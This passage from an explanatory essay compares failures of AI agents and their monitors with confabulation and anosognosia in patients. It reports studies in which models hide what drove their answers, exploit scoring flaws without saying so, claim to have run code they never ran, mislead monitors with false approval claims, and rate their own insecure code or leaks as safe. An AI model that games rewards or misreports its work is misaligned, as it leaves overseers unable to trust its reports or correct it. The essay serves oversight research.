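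The same work includes a case that looks less innocent. The researchers asked the model to multiply five by a cosine that was too hard for it to calculate, and mentioned that they had got 4. The model wrote out steps that led to 4, but internally it had started from 4 and worked backwards to find a cosine value that would produce it.

### Reasons missing from the reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested how much this text leaves out. The researchers asked models each multiple-choice question twice, once normally and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A or hidden data containing the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers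 checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's unfaithful explanations were longer on average than its faithful ones, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity. Further training on hard problems raised the rate of faithful explanations at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

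In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time. In five of the six settings, they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

These models date from early 2025, and the percentages may well be different for current ones. Whatever the percentages, a model that leaves out a hint still has it in its context, whereas P.S. couldn't mention the snow because the speaking half of his brain had never seen it. The model may have learned that explanations which mention a leaked answer look bad, or it may simply write the kind of argument that usually accompanies an answer. Only the first would be anything like concealment, and the percentages don't show which is happening.

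### Can models observe themselves at all?

Some models seem to have partial access to their own processing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. It hardly ever reported one when Lindsey had planted nothing, so its correct answers were not just lucky guesses.

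Another of Lindsey's experiments closely resembles choice blindness. He put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. But if he also planted the concept of bread in the model's activity from before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it.

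The model therefore seems to have checked the word against some trace of its earlier activity, and it went wrong when Lindsey tampered with that trace. This matches a human theory much better than the arithmetic case does. It resembles Schnider's account, in which the check receives something with the wrong label. Still, the model failed to detect most planted concepts, and it may use different methods for different tasks.

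Research since then has not settled how far this ability goes. Some studies in Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey report reflective behaviour in language models, while others conclude that the models are still far from giving useful judgements of their own confidence. Asking a model to reflect can bring its stated uncertainty closer to its real uncertainty. But in other work the survey cites, models that reason at length reinforced their own errors as they reflected, and stayed confident throughout.

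### Work reported as done

An agent's false explanation may do no harm if its answer is right, but a false report that it has finished a task is more dangerous because the user may stop checking. Gumaan's small office agent made a crude form of this false report when it announced actions instead of carrying them out.

More capable models have produced much more elaborate stories. The research organisation Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 in *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* (2025). The model had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have done so, in one case on a laptop of its own. When a user asked for a prime number and then pointed out that its answer wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying mistake.

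Transluce suggested that one cause was a memory gap. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after each turn, so when the user later asked how the model had got a result, it had to fill the gap from what remained in the conversation. Training could also have contributed, for example if it rewarded confident answers more than admissions of ignorance.

OpenAI measured a related failure by removing the pictures from questions about scientific charts. According to *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. This test is close to asking a patient about Princess Lolita, who doesn't exist. Patients who act on their confabulations mostly pass that test, so o3's failure is more like the gap-filling described by the old theory than like their disorder. The large drop from o3 to GPT-5 suggests that training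 can greatly reduce this failure.

Schnider mentions that confabulating patients may remember an event they have only talked about as if it had really happened. An agent could make a similar mistake, because its context also mixes talk with events. The context may contain the sentence "Next I will run the tests" and, much later, a request for a summary. If the agent treats the plan as a record of what it did, it will report that it ran the tests. An engineer could check this by labelling every plan as not yet carried out. If this label made false reports rarer and an irrelevant label of the same length did not, confusion between plans and events would be a likely cause.

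An agent's account of its work can be checked against other evidence. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the code around a model its harness. The harness handles calls to outside tools, so its log can show whether the agent ran any tests. A file system or database can show whether the requested change exists. Such checks are easy when the task leaves a definite trace, but they can't establish that an agent read a document carefully or considered an alternative.

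### When the agent misleads the monitor

A false account from the base agent can mislead a monitor that applies its rules correctly. If the agent falsely writes that the user approved a deletion, a monitor that relies on this claim may allow the command. Good evidence shows that models' explanations leave out what drove their answers, and there are well-documented cases of agents reporting actions they never took. There is much less evidence on how often this leads a monitor to the wrong verdict, because most of these experiments compared the account with the model's behaviour and did not include a monitor.

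Claude Code's auto mode avoids part of the problem by withholding the agent's explanations from its monitor, but this withholds the true explanations too. It might be better to show the monitor each claim with the log entry that supports it, and to treat any claim without an entry as unproven.

Reading an agent's reasoning can still be useful, for example when the agent writes that it plans to delete a backup. The hint experiments show only that a model can be influenced by something it never mentions, so a monitor can't rule out a problem just because the reasoning doesn't mention one.

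### When the monitor misreports its own reasons

A monitor can also give a false reason for its own verdict. Suppose it blocks a command and reports that the command would delete files outside the project, when the word "production" in a folder name actually triggered the block. The verdict may be right, but an engineer who reads the explanation will adjust the rule about files outside the project, and the monitor will keep blocking harmless commands in that folder and missing dangerous ones elsewhere.

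Direct evidence for this is scarce. The closest experiment is by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models short stories about two people and asked which had behaved badly, then moved a weak piece of evidence from one person to the other. Models sometimes blamed the same person both times, in line with a social stereotype, and cited the evidence only when it counted against that person. Their explanations didn't mention the stereotype. Judging who did wrong is fairly similar to a monitor's job, but those models are several generations old, and none was supervising an agent.

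An engineer can test a monitor in the same way. If the monitor's stated reason for a verdict is that files are outside the project, the engineer can move them inside and keep everything else the same. If the verdict doesn't change, the stated reason probably wasn't the deciding one. The engineer can then rename the folder. These tests take two extra calls to the monitor and don't require looking inside the model. They are less necessary for monitors with exact rules, because anyone can check their reasons directly. For example, when the Modular Agentic Planner's Monitor rejected a move for breaking a rule, the position of the numbers showed whether the move broke that rule.

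### Whether "good faith" applies to a model

Unfaithful explanation meets Schulz and Scheuber's cause criterion well. Researchers asked the same model the same question with and without a hint, and Lindsey could create a false claim of intention by planting a concept. The evidence is weaker for false completion reports. Transluce's idea that discarded reasoning leads to them is plausible, but testing it would require comparing two copies of a model, only one of which keeps its earlier reasoning. If that copy stops inventing actions, the loss of the reasoning was the cause.

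Alternative explanations are a bigger problem for confabulation than for perseveration. When Claude said it had done a sum by carrying the 1, it was most likely imitating human explanations. Other false accounts may come from training that rewards answers that look finished, and some may be closer to lies.

How closely these cases correspond to human confabulation depends on the theory of confabulation used. No experiment described here shows a model producing a false claim and then losing the ability to reject it, as Hirstein's theory requires. The arithmetic case shares one feature with the split-brain cases, which is that the explanation was made without access to the cause. Lindsey's experiment with the planted word comes closest to meeting the criterion, because tampering with the record changed the verdict as a theory of mislabelled memory would predict. However, the experiment tested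 only one artificial situation in one company's models.

Good faith is even harder to establish. In patients, the best evidence for it is their behavior. The psychiatrist kept walking out of therapy to look for patients, though she gained nothing by it. An agent's later actions could provide similar evidence. An agent that reports that a file exists and then tries to open it is at least acting consistently with its report, while one that avoids every step that needs the file, without saying so, probably has the correct information somewhere. Grassi's pupil measurements suggest a second kind of evidence, a signal independent of the speaker's own account. For a model, that would mean finding an internal representation of the truth at the moment it writes the falsehood.

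Even that might not settle the matter, since a model can represent a fact without using it to write its report. And if a model has no beliefs in the relevant sense, it can't be sincere or insincere. No one has established that any of the models described here gave a false report in good faith, so "confabulation" is at best a hypothesis about why an agent's report is false. An incident report can more safely say "false completion report" or "unfaithful explanation", because an engineer can verify either without deciding what the model believed.

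## Monitors that share the faults of what they monitor

Accurate reports are little help to a monitor that has the same fault as the system it watches. Some strokes cause an extreme form of this problem. A patient known as CR had a paralysed left arm but always said it could move normally. According to *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, when an examiner asked her to move it, she tried, and after a few seconds she seemed satisfied with the result.

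CR had anosognosia, which is unawareness of one's own deficit after brain damage. *The neurological implications of metacognition* reports it in 10% to 18% of patients with weakness on one side after a recent stroke. The damage is usually in the right half of the brain. Some patients deny blindness instead. In *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease*, Maddula, Lutton and Keegan (2009) describe an 83-year-old woman whose strokes had damaged the visual areas on both sides of her brain. She walked into objects, denied that she had lost her sight, and confabulated about her surroundings.

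Patients who are unaware of their own paralysis, a condition called anosognosia, aren't generally confused. They judge how hard everyday tasks are as well as healthy people do, according to *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*. A patient can also be unaware of one disability and fully aware of another. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, takes this as a sign that the brain may monitor different abilities separately rather than through one general supervisor in the frontal lobes. If so, a single stroke could destroy both an ability and its monitor.

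### Mistaking the plan for the movement

Most theories of anosognosia for paralysis start from how people normally control their movements. When the brain plans a movement, it also predicts how the movement will look and feel, then compares that prediction with sensory feedback. If someone tries to move an arm and it stays still, the mismatch should be large.

*Selective improvement of anosognosia for hemiplegia during transcranial direct current stimulation* gives two possible reasons why patients don't notice their paralysis. The brain regions that compare intended with actual movement may be damaged, or the sensory information they need may never arrive. Many patients also ignore everything on their left, which could keep them from getting the evidence. But Gainotti points to patients who still denied their weakness when the affected limb was on their right, where they could see it.

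The neurologist Kenneth Heilman, whom *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* identifies as a leading proponent of the "feedforward" theory, offered another explanation. If a patient never forms an intention to move, the brain makes no prediction that a motionless arm could contradict.

When healthy people draw lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines become oval. Garbarini, Piedimonte and colleagues (2012), in *‘Moving’ a paralysed hand*, asked patients with anosognosia to draw lines with the good hand and circles with the paralysed one. Their lines became oval too, about as much as in healthy people who moved both hands. Patients who knew they were paralysed showed no such effect.

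The paralysed hand drew nothing, so the distortion must have come from a plan to draw circles. This is strong evidence against Heilman's explanation, at least for patients who feel they have moved. Garbarini and Pia (2013) point out in *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors* that not all patients with anosognosia have this feeling. The result can't distinguish between the other two explanations, because both leave the plan intact.

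In *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error*, Preston and Newport (2014) favour a variant in which the comparison still works but only a very large mismatch reaches awareness. They had earlier studied a patient, GG, who was also unaware of errors made with his good arm. When they distorted what he saw of his reaches, he made crude corrections, so some part of his brain was evidently still detecting the error, but he never noticed the distortion or the corrections.

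Preston and Newport then trained 22 healthy people with randomly distorted feedback. Afterwards the participants judged 68.7% of the movements they saw to be their own, compared with 62.9% after undistorted training, and their aim was no worse. The threshold for noticing an error can therefore shift, but these distortions were at most 12 degrees, a much subtler error than an arm that doesn't move.

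In patients who can still plan a movement, the sense of having moved seems to come from the plan. The monitor uses the actor's intention as evidence of what the actor did. This may not fully explain the disorder. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* links it to damage in three brain systems, including those for emotion and attention. Babinski, who named the condition, also noted that some of his patients had been afraid of paralysis for years.

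### A model that can't report its own damage

In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) looked for something similar in language models. They used quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and can make the model worse. They asked the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four open models whether anything was wrong with them, whether they were quantized, and how many bits each of their weights had.

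None of the models could reliably identify its own bit-width, even though a simple classifier that read their internal activity could distinguish the three versions almost perfectly after the first quantized layer, where chance would give 33%. Further training taught the models to report their bit-width without error, but only for the quantization method used in training, because they had learned to recognise the marks of that method rather than quantization in general.

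Showing the models their own writing did not help either. Izawa and colleagues contrast this with patients who regain awareness after watching themselves on video. But a video of a motionless arm makes the deficit obvious, whereas the models' writing contained so little evidence that even a trained classifier identified the version from the text less than 40% of the time.

"Anosognosia" is a poor name for this result, because the undamaged models couldn't report their state reliably either. Izawa and colleagues say the models probably never developed the monitoring that patients have lost. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) rejects the term for a different failure, in which models working in a team recognised a defect and still delivered a clean-looking report. It instead uses "anosodiaphoria", the clinical word for patients who know about their disability but seem unconcerned.

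### Going easy on one's own work

A model can often detect a fault in a piece of work and then miss the same fault when the work appears to be its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on four sets of tasks. In the first, the models wrote fixes for real software problems, and the projects' tests showed which fixes worked. In the second, instructions planted in the code led the models to write insecure code. The third involved computer use, such as dealing with scam emails, and the fourth involved an office assistant that could leak confidential documents.

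The models then rated actions from 0 to 10 for correctness or risk. In the baseline, a user presented the action in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" format, the action appeared as the model's own last reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produced the action and rated it in one reply. Khullar and colleagues compared ratings of the same action across formats, so the action's quality and style can't explain a difference in ratings.

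AUROC measures how well the ratings separated working fixes from broken ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5.

Suppose a monitor rates two working fixes 8 and 6, and two broken ones 5 and 2. The working fix has the higher rating in all four working-broken pairs, so the AUROC is 1. If the monitor raises only the broken fixes' ratings, to 7 and 5, the working fix rated 6 is now below the broken one rated 7, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. Raising all four ratings by the same amount would not have changed the AUROC.

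GPT-5's ratings of its own fixes had an AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means it rated a broken fix better than a working one in about 1%, 8% and 11% of pairs, respectively. As in the example, the main change from the new conversation was that broken fixes got better ratings.

Some of the other shifts were much larger. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve insecure code when the code seemed to be its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 for risk in a new conversation and 0 when the leak was its own. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

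Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. In a new conversation, each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The bias came from the work's position in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually produced the work. Khullar and colleagues also let Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer, but this did not reliably help.

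The result also exposes a weakness in how developers test monitors, which is often on a fixed set of examples that people or other models wrote. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes, the AUROC was 0.99 even with the fixes placed in Claude's own turn. A developer who saw only that score would overestimate how well a model reviews its own code. This problem doesn't arise everywhere, because in the computer-use scenarios the ratings shifted even though the models hadn't produced the actions.

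Khullar and colleagues don't know what causes the bias. Their tasks were also short, so the size of the bias in an agent that has been working for hours is unknown.

### Different models, same mistakes

A new conversation removes the model's earlier turns but leaves its weights unchanged. If the model is wrong about how a command works, it will probably make the same mistake as a monitor. Schulz and Scheuber exclude copies from their forecasting test for a similar reason. When a copy agrees with the original, this may be the same model answering a reworded question.

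In *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Han, Zhang and Yang (2026) treat having the same model generate and monitor answers as a structural cause of failed self-correction. Their paper is theoretical, but it cites experiments in which models revised their answers without outside feedback and either did not improve them or made them worse.

One remedy is to use a different model as the monitor, but this works less well if different models make the same mistakes, and two studies from 2025 suggest that they often do.

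Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, average agreement was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

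Some of this agreement may be harmless. Certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that are both right will count as sharing an error. But a model used as a judge also tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure that wouldn't make two models look alike merely because both are usually right. Their measure, CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

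CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90% of questions right, and each question has four options. If their errors were independent, both would be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. When both were wrong, they would pick the same wrong option a third of the time, so chance agreement is about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. Independent models score 0 and identical ones approach 1. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can also reflect differences in confidence.

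Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. This may be partly because better models resemble good judges more, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

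Both studies found that the more capable models are, the more similar their mistakes are. In Kim's data, this held even for models from different companies with different designs. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

### What shared errors cost

The harm from shared errors is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability that the agent gets an action wrong, q the probability that the monitor misjudges an action, and r the correlation between the two kinds of error. The probability that both go wrong on the same action is

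P(both err) = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The first term is the probability that both errors would occur if they were independent. The second is their covariance, which equals their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations. An error that occurs with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

If p and q are both 0.1, independent errors coincide with a probability of 0.01. With a correlation of 0.5, the second term is 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045, and the total rises to 0.055. The table applies this to 1,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong.

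| Monitor | Wrong actions it lets through | Good actions it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Errs 10% of the time, independently of the agent | 10 | 90 |
| Errs 10% of the time, correlation 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| Errs 20% of the time, independently of the agent | 20 | 180 |

The first two monitors have the same overall accuracy, but the second lets through more than half of the agent's errors. The third is wrong twice as often but stops far more of the agent's errors, though it also blocks 180 good actions.

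Neither 2025 study gives a value of r for this formula. Kim's 60% is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and CAPA also counts the questions that both get right. An engineer doesn't need r and can instead collect the agent's actual mistakes and count how many the monitor passes. Anthropic's 17% miss rate for auto mode is a figure of this kind.

### Choosing a repair

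**A fresh context** has the most direct support. When Khullar and colleagues changed only how they presented the action, the monitor's ratings became much more accurate. A fresh context takes more computation than a follow-up question because the monitor can't reuse the computation already done for the agent's conversation. Claude Code's auto mode already runs its check separately from the agent's conversation.

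Some patients benefit from a similar change of viewpoint. *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* describes two who regained awareness of their paralysis after seeing themselves on video, 15 and 89 days after their strokes. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* suggests that video works by letting patients judge themselves as they would judge someone else. The improvement doesn't always last. Gainotti mentions a patient who became aware through video, found it extremely distressing, and tried to avoid further sessions.

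**A monitor from a different developer** should also remove most of the bias towards the agent's own work, judging by Claude's ratings of GPT-5's code. It should help less with shared blind spots. In Kim's leaderboard data, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after adjusting for accuracy and other factors, so changing the developer removes only a small part of the overlap. An engineer would do better to test several candidates on the agent's real errors and choose the one that catches the most, whichever company made it.

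**External checks** avoid the problem if their errors have different causes from the model's. The software projects' own tests could reveal a broken fix even if GPT-5 rated it highly. Han, Zhang and Yang argue that self-checking is reliable only when tied to signals from outside the model, and the same reasoning applies to two models that miss similar errors. But many decisions have no such test, and if the agent writes the tests as well as the code, a misunderstanding of the task can end up in both.

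### Is it anosognosia?

Self-attribution bias meets Schulz and Scheuber's cause criterion. The same model rated the same action differently when only the action's place in the conversation changed, so the effect came from the context. The evidence on shared errors is weaker, because Kim and Goel compared existing models that differ in many ways. Shared training text is a likely cause of these errors, but neither study varied it.

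Khullar and colleagues also addressed several alternative explanations. If the prompt had made the model more lenient in general, its ratings of other models' work would have risen just as much, and they usually didn't. The model might still be imitating people who defend what they have done, since its training text contains many examples. If so, telling it "you wrote this" should have prompted the same defence, but this hardly changed the ratings. A forecast by another model would test this explanation more thoroughly, but they didn't run one.

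The comparison with anosognosia fails on the correspondence criterion. GPT-5 had the complete code in front of it in every format, so no signal was missing. It could still compare good code with bad, as it showed by doing so almost perfectly in a new conversation. A higher threshold for noticing errors doesn't fit GPT-5's results either. It would make a monitor more lenient towards everything, as Preston and Newport's participants were after training, but it wouldn't change the AUROC, and GPT-5's AUROC fell.

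Khullar and colleagues make a more modest comparison, with healthy people who keep favouring a choice because they made it. That fits better, although nobody has tested whether the two biases have the same mechanism. An even simpler comparison for models with shared blind spots is two students who learned from the same faulty textbook. One shouldn't mark the other's exam because they would both miss the same errors, and an engineer can understand this without neurology.

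## Whether control needs a separate supervisor

Comparing a failed AI monitor with a damaged frontal lobe assumes that human control also comes from a separate part that watches a base system and corrects it. The monitor in Claude Code's auto mode is known to be such a part because engineers built it. Psychologists have never agreed that the brain contains anything similar, and one influential model of everyday action has no separate supervisor.

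### Routines after frontal damage

The main clinical argument for a separate supervisor is that frontal damage often spares familiar actions. Lhermitte's patients handled objects competently without being asked to, while other frontal patients fail at card sorting or at managing several errands. In Norman and Shallice's model, these patients have kept contention scheduling but lost the supervisor. *Role of Frontal Functions in Executing Routine Sequential Tasks* (Niki, Kumada and colleagues, 2019) notes that other researchers have linked the supervisor to the prefrontal cortex, and contention scheduling to the motor cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

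From the 1990s, Shallice, Paul Burgess and the neuropsychologist Donald Stuss divided the single all-purpose supervisor into several functions. Stuss and colleagues compared patients with damage in different places and linked starting and sustaining a response to the upper inner part of the frontal lobes, setting up a task's rules to the outer left side, and checking to the outer right side. On this view, a patient can lose one kind of control and keep the others, but each kind is still separate from the routines it controls.

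However, frontal damage does affect routines. Niki and colleagues describe an experiment in which patients with damage only to the right frontal lobe had to wrap a gift. The materials included calligraphy tools, and the instructions said that participants need not use everything. One patient wrote out a list of gifts in calligraphy and then wrapped the present. None of the healthy participants wrote a list. The patients seldom skipped a step or got the order wrong, so they still knew the routine, but they added an extra activity to it.

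Niki and colleagues conclude that the frontal lobes help with familiar tasks too, by fitting them to the situation. They sort errors in everyday action under five functions: inhibition, checking, matching actions to objects, ordering the steps, and fitting the task to its context. The scheme is tentative, because many of the patients it is based on also had damage outside the frontal lobes, and most kinds of error probably have several causes.

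### What a double dissociation proves

Suppose a patient completes 90% of routine tasks and 40% of novel ones. Perhaps novel tasks depend on a part of the brain that the patient has lost, but novel tasks may also just be harder, in which case any damage would affect them more. A second patient with the opposite scores would rule out difficulty as the explanation, because novel tasks can't be both harder and easier than routine ones. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of results a double dissociation and have often taken it as proof that two tasks depend on separate parts of the brain.

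For routine and novel action, the second kind of patient is hard to find. The traditional candidates had ideational apraxia, a loss of the ability to carry out everyday sequences with objects, usually attributed to damage in the left hemisphere. Later studies found it after damage elsewhere and made it harder to distinguish from the disorder that frontal patients have. Some researchers now call both action disorganization syndrome, a name that doesn't specify where the damage is.

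Even a perfect double dissociation would not prove that two abilities depend on separate modules. The psychologist David Plaut demonstrated this in 1995 with a neural network that he and Shallice had built to model reading disorders. The network read words by way of their meaning. One set of connections turned letters into a rough meaning, and a second set, arranged in a loop, cleaned it up. When Plaut damaged the first set, the network had more trouble with abstract words than with concrete ones. When he severely damaged the loop, it had more trouble with concrete words.

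Every word used both sets of connections, although a neuropsychologist who saw only the scores might have concluded that the network had separate modules for abstract and concrete words. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they gained more from the clean-up loop and lost more when Plaut damaged it. The two sets of connections did different jobs, so a double dissociation is still evidence of some specialisation, but it doesn't show that the specialised parts match the tasks the researcher tested. Even if neurologists found patients who could do only routine tasks and others who could do only novel ones, the brain might still have no part whose job is supervision.

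### Coffee without a supervisor

In 2004 Plaut and Matthew Botvinick, who had helped to develop the conflict-monitoring theory, applied the same approach to action. Botvinick and Plaut, in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, describe a network that makes instant coffee in a simulated kitchen. Its input is a list of features of the object it is looking at and the object it is holding, such as "cup", "one handle" and "clear liquid". Its output is one of 19 actions, which include pouring, stirring and looking at the spoon. Between them are 50 hidden units. The activation of each unit (aⱼ) depends on the activations of the units that feed it (aᵢ) and the weights of the connections (wᵢⱼ):

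aⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ aᵢwᵢⱼ))

A unit's activation is 0.5 when its total input is 0, and about 0.88 when its total input is 2. The hidden units also receive one another's activations from the previous step, so each step begins with some information about earlier steps. No unit stands for "make coffee" or "add sugar".

Botvinick and Plaut trained the network on four versions of a 37-step coffee routine, with the sugar added before or after the cream and taken from a packet or a bowl. They also trained it on a shorter tea routine and on 267 single-step examples of what can be done with the objects. After 20,000 passes through this material, it made no errors in 300 test runs.

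The hard steps are those where the scene doesn't determine the next action. After the cream is added, the cup looks the same with or without sugar, but the network must either look for the sugar or put down the spoon and drink. It chooses correctly because the pattern in its hidden units differs slightly between the two cases. Small differences in this pattern also encode whether it is making coffee or tea.

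Botvinick and Plaut think their network copes better with variation than a hierarchy of schemas would. They imagine a waiter with three regular customers, who take no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls in their coffee. A single schema for adding sugar wouldn't allow the amount to vary, but three separate schemas wouldn't reflect how much the routines have in common. A retrained network made all three coffees without error, using very similar patterns of activity for the steps they shared.

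### Adding noise

Botvinick and Plaut then added random noise to the hidden units after every step. A little noise produced the slips that healthy people make when distracted. The network usually went wrong at the transition between two parts of the task, then carried out a whole familiar sequence in the wrong place, such as adding sugar a second time or putting cream in tea. Putting cream in tea, a capture error, became more likely as coffee became more common in training. Its odds were 0.02 when the network had trained on tea five times as often as coffee, 0.07 when it had trained on both equally, and 0.15 when it had trained on coffee five times as often as tea.

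More noise broke up the sequences themselves. The table shows the share of actions that did not belong to any completed part of the task.

| Variance of the noise | Stray actions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 1% |
| 0.20 | 3% |
| 0.30 | 11% |
| 0.40 | 42% |
| 0.50 | 58% |

A patient known as HH followed a similar course in reverse. About a month after his disorder began, roughly half of his actions while making coffee at breakfast were stray, and the share fell gradually over the next month. At high noise, the network also spent much of its time picking objects up and putting them down, as severely affected patients do.

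The network does not match patients perfectly. With a noise variance of 0.20, 77% of its errors were omissions, compared with about 30% to 40% of patients' errors in most studies. Botvinick and Plaut's simplified scoring scheme may account for some of the difference, and omissions do make up a large majority of errors in the most impaired patients.

The network's most impressive success was its counterintuitive prediction that an interruption halfway through adding the cream should cause more mistakes at the next transition than an interruption just before that transition. The network's patterns for "sugar already added" and "no sugar yet" are most alike in the middle of the cream routine, so noise can most easily turn one into the other there. The mistake appears only later, when the network selects either adding sugar or drinking. Botvinick and Bylsma tested this prediction by interrupting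 healthy people as they made coffee, and found more errors after interruptions in the middle of a routine.

In this network, the hidden pattern biases the choice between actions that the scene suggests, as Norman and Shallice's supervisor does. But the network performs only tasks it has practised, and Norman and Shallice never thought that practised coffee-making needed a supervisor, so the network directly challenges their idea of schemas. It shows that a system can bias its own actions without a separate part for doing so, but it can't show that the brain works the same way when someone makes coffee in a friend's unfamiliar kitchen.

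### Cooper and Shallice's reply

Cooper and Shallice's own model of coffee-making has a unit for each schema. The units are arranged in levels, and goals control when activation passes from one level to the next. The model also makes errors like those of patients. Weakening the influence of higher levels on lower ones makes it omit steps, and weakening the competition between schemas makes it repeat steps.

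Botvinick and Plaut object that one kind of damage should be enough. They also point out that, without special additions, the model never repeats a whole part of the task after doing something else in between, although people sometimes do. Omissions also don't make up a growing share of its errors as the damage increases. Its builders put in the hierarchy by hand, so the model doesn't explain how anyone could learn it.

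Cooper and Shallice answered in 2006, in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*. They ran further simulations, argued that these exposed theoretical and empirical difficulties for the network, and concluded that schemas and goals must exist as explicit structures that cause behaviour. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* objects more specifically that the way the network learned was implausible and that the network can't explain how people direct their actions at goals.

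The second complaint is more serious for a theory of control. A person who wants sweet coffee and finds the sugar bowl empty may look for honey. The network learned to reproduce sequences that contain sugar, but it does not represent sweetness as a goal it could achieve by other means. Botvinick and Plaut's partial answer is that networks generalise. Someone who enters an unfamiliar fast-food restaurant knows roughly what to do because it resembles others. But resemblance to past sequences helps less when none of them included the right action.

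Supporters of the hierarchical account can also address the waiter example, because a schema can contain a slot, such as "number of spoonfuls", that takes a different value for each customer. Botvinick and Plaut reply that slots require a sharp distinction between tasks that share a schema and tasks that don't. Spreading peanut butter and spreading jelly might well share one, but it is unclear whether icing a cake or waxing a car should use it too.

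Botvinick and Plaut (2006) responded in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* that their critics had mistaken superficial implementation details for matters of theory and had underestimated what recurrent networks can do. Cooper and Shallice published the final reply, *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed*, in the same issue of the journal.

Later work moved towards a compromise. *A connectionist approach to modelling the flexible control of routine activities* (Ruh, Cooper and Mareschal, 2009) presents a recurrent network that has explicit goal units but learns its action sequences and goals together, from simulated rewards. This seems the right direction. The confirmed prediction about interruptions is good evidence that people keep their place in a routine with something like Botvinick and Plaut's shifting pattern. The objection about goals counts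 against Botvinick and Plaut's 2004 network, but not against learned networks in general.

### Who supervises the supervisor

A supervisor can explain a person's behaviour only if we can also explain what the supervisor does. Suppose a person avoids the wrong cupboard because their supervisor favoured the right one. We then need to explain why the supervisor favoured it, and if the explanation is a higher supervisor, we have to explain that one too. This is the homunculus problem, which Botvinick and colleagues' conflict monitor was meant to avoid.

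Their solution was to have the monitor only multiply activations, which requires no intelligence. This can determine when a person needs more control, but not which task the control should favour.

Models that learn control are meant to solve this second part. In some of them, a network based on the basal ganglia learns from reward when to store something in working memory and when to leave the memory unchanged. In a task like Duncan's letter-monitoring test, storing the plus or minus sign leads to correct answers, so the connections that stored it become stronger. Connections that store a digit the network should ignore weaken, because storing the digit doesn't help. After enough practice, the network controls its own responses without any part of it having to understand the instructions.

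Botvinick and Plaut's network avoids a homunculus during the task, because no part of it supervises another. They object that Cooper and Shallice's model holds back each action until the earlier ones are complete without explaining how it detects completion. But their own network relied on a well-informed teacher during training, which supplied the correct scene at every step, whatever action the network had chosen, and the correct next action to learn from. Botvinick and Plaut suggest that in people the teacher may be a second, faster memory system, but this doesn't explain how the faster system learned the routine. Learning from reward requires less information, only how well things went, but something still has to determine what counts as going well.

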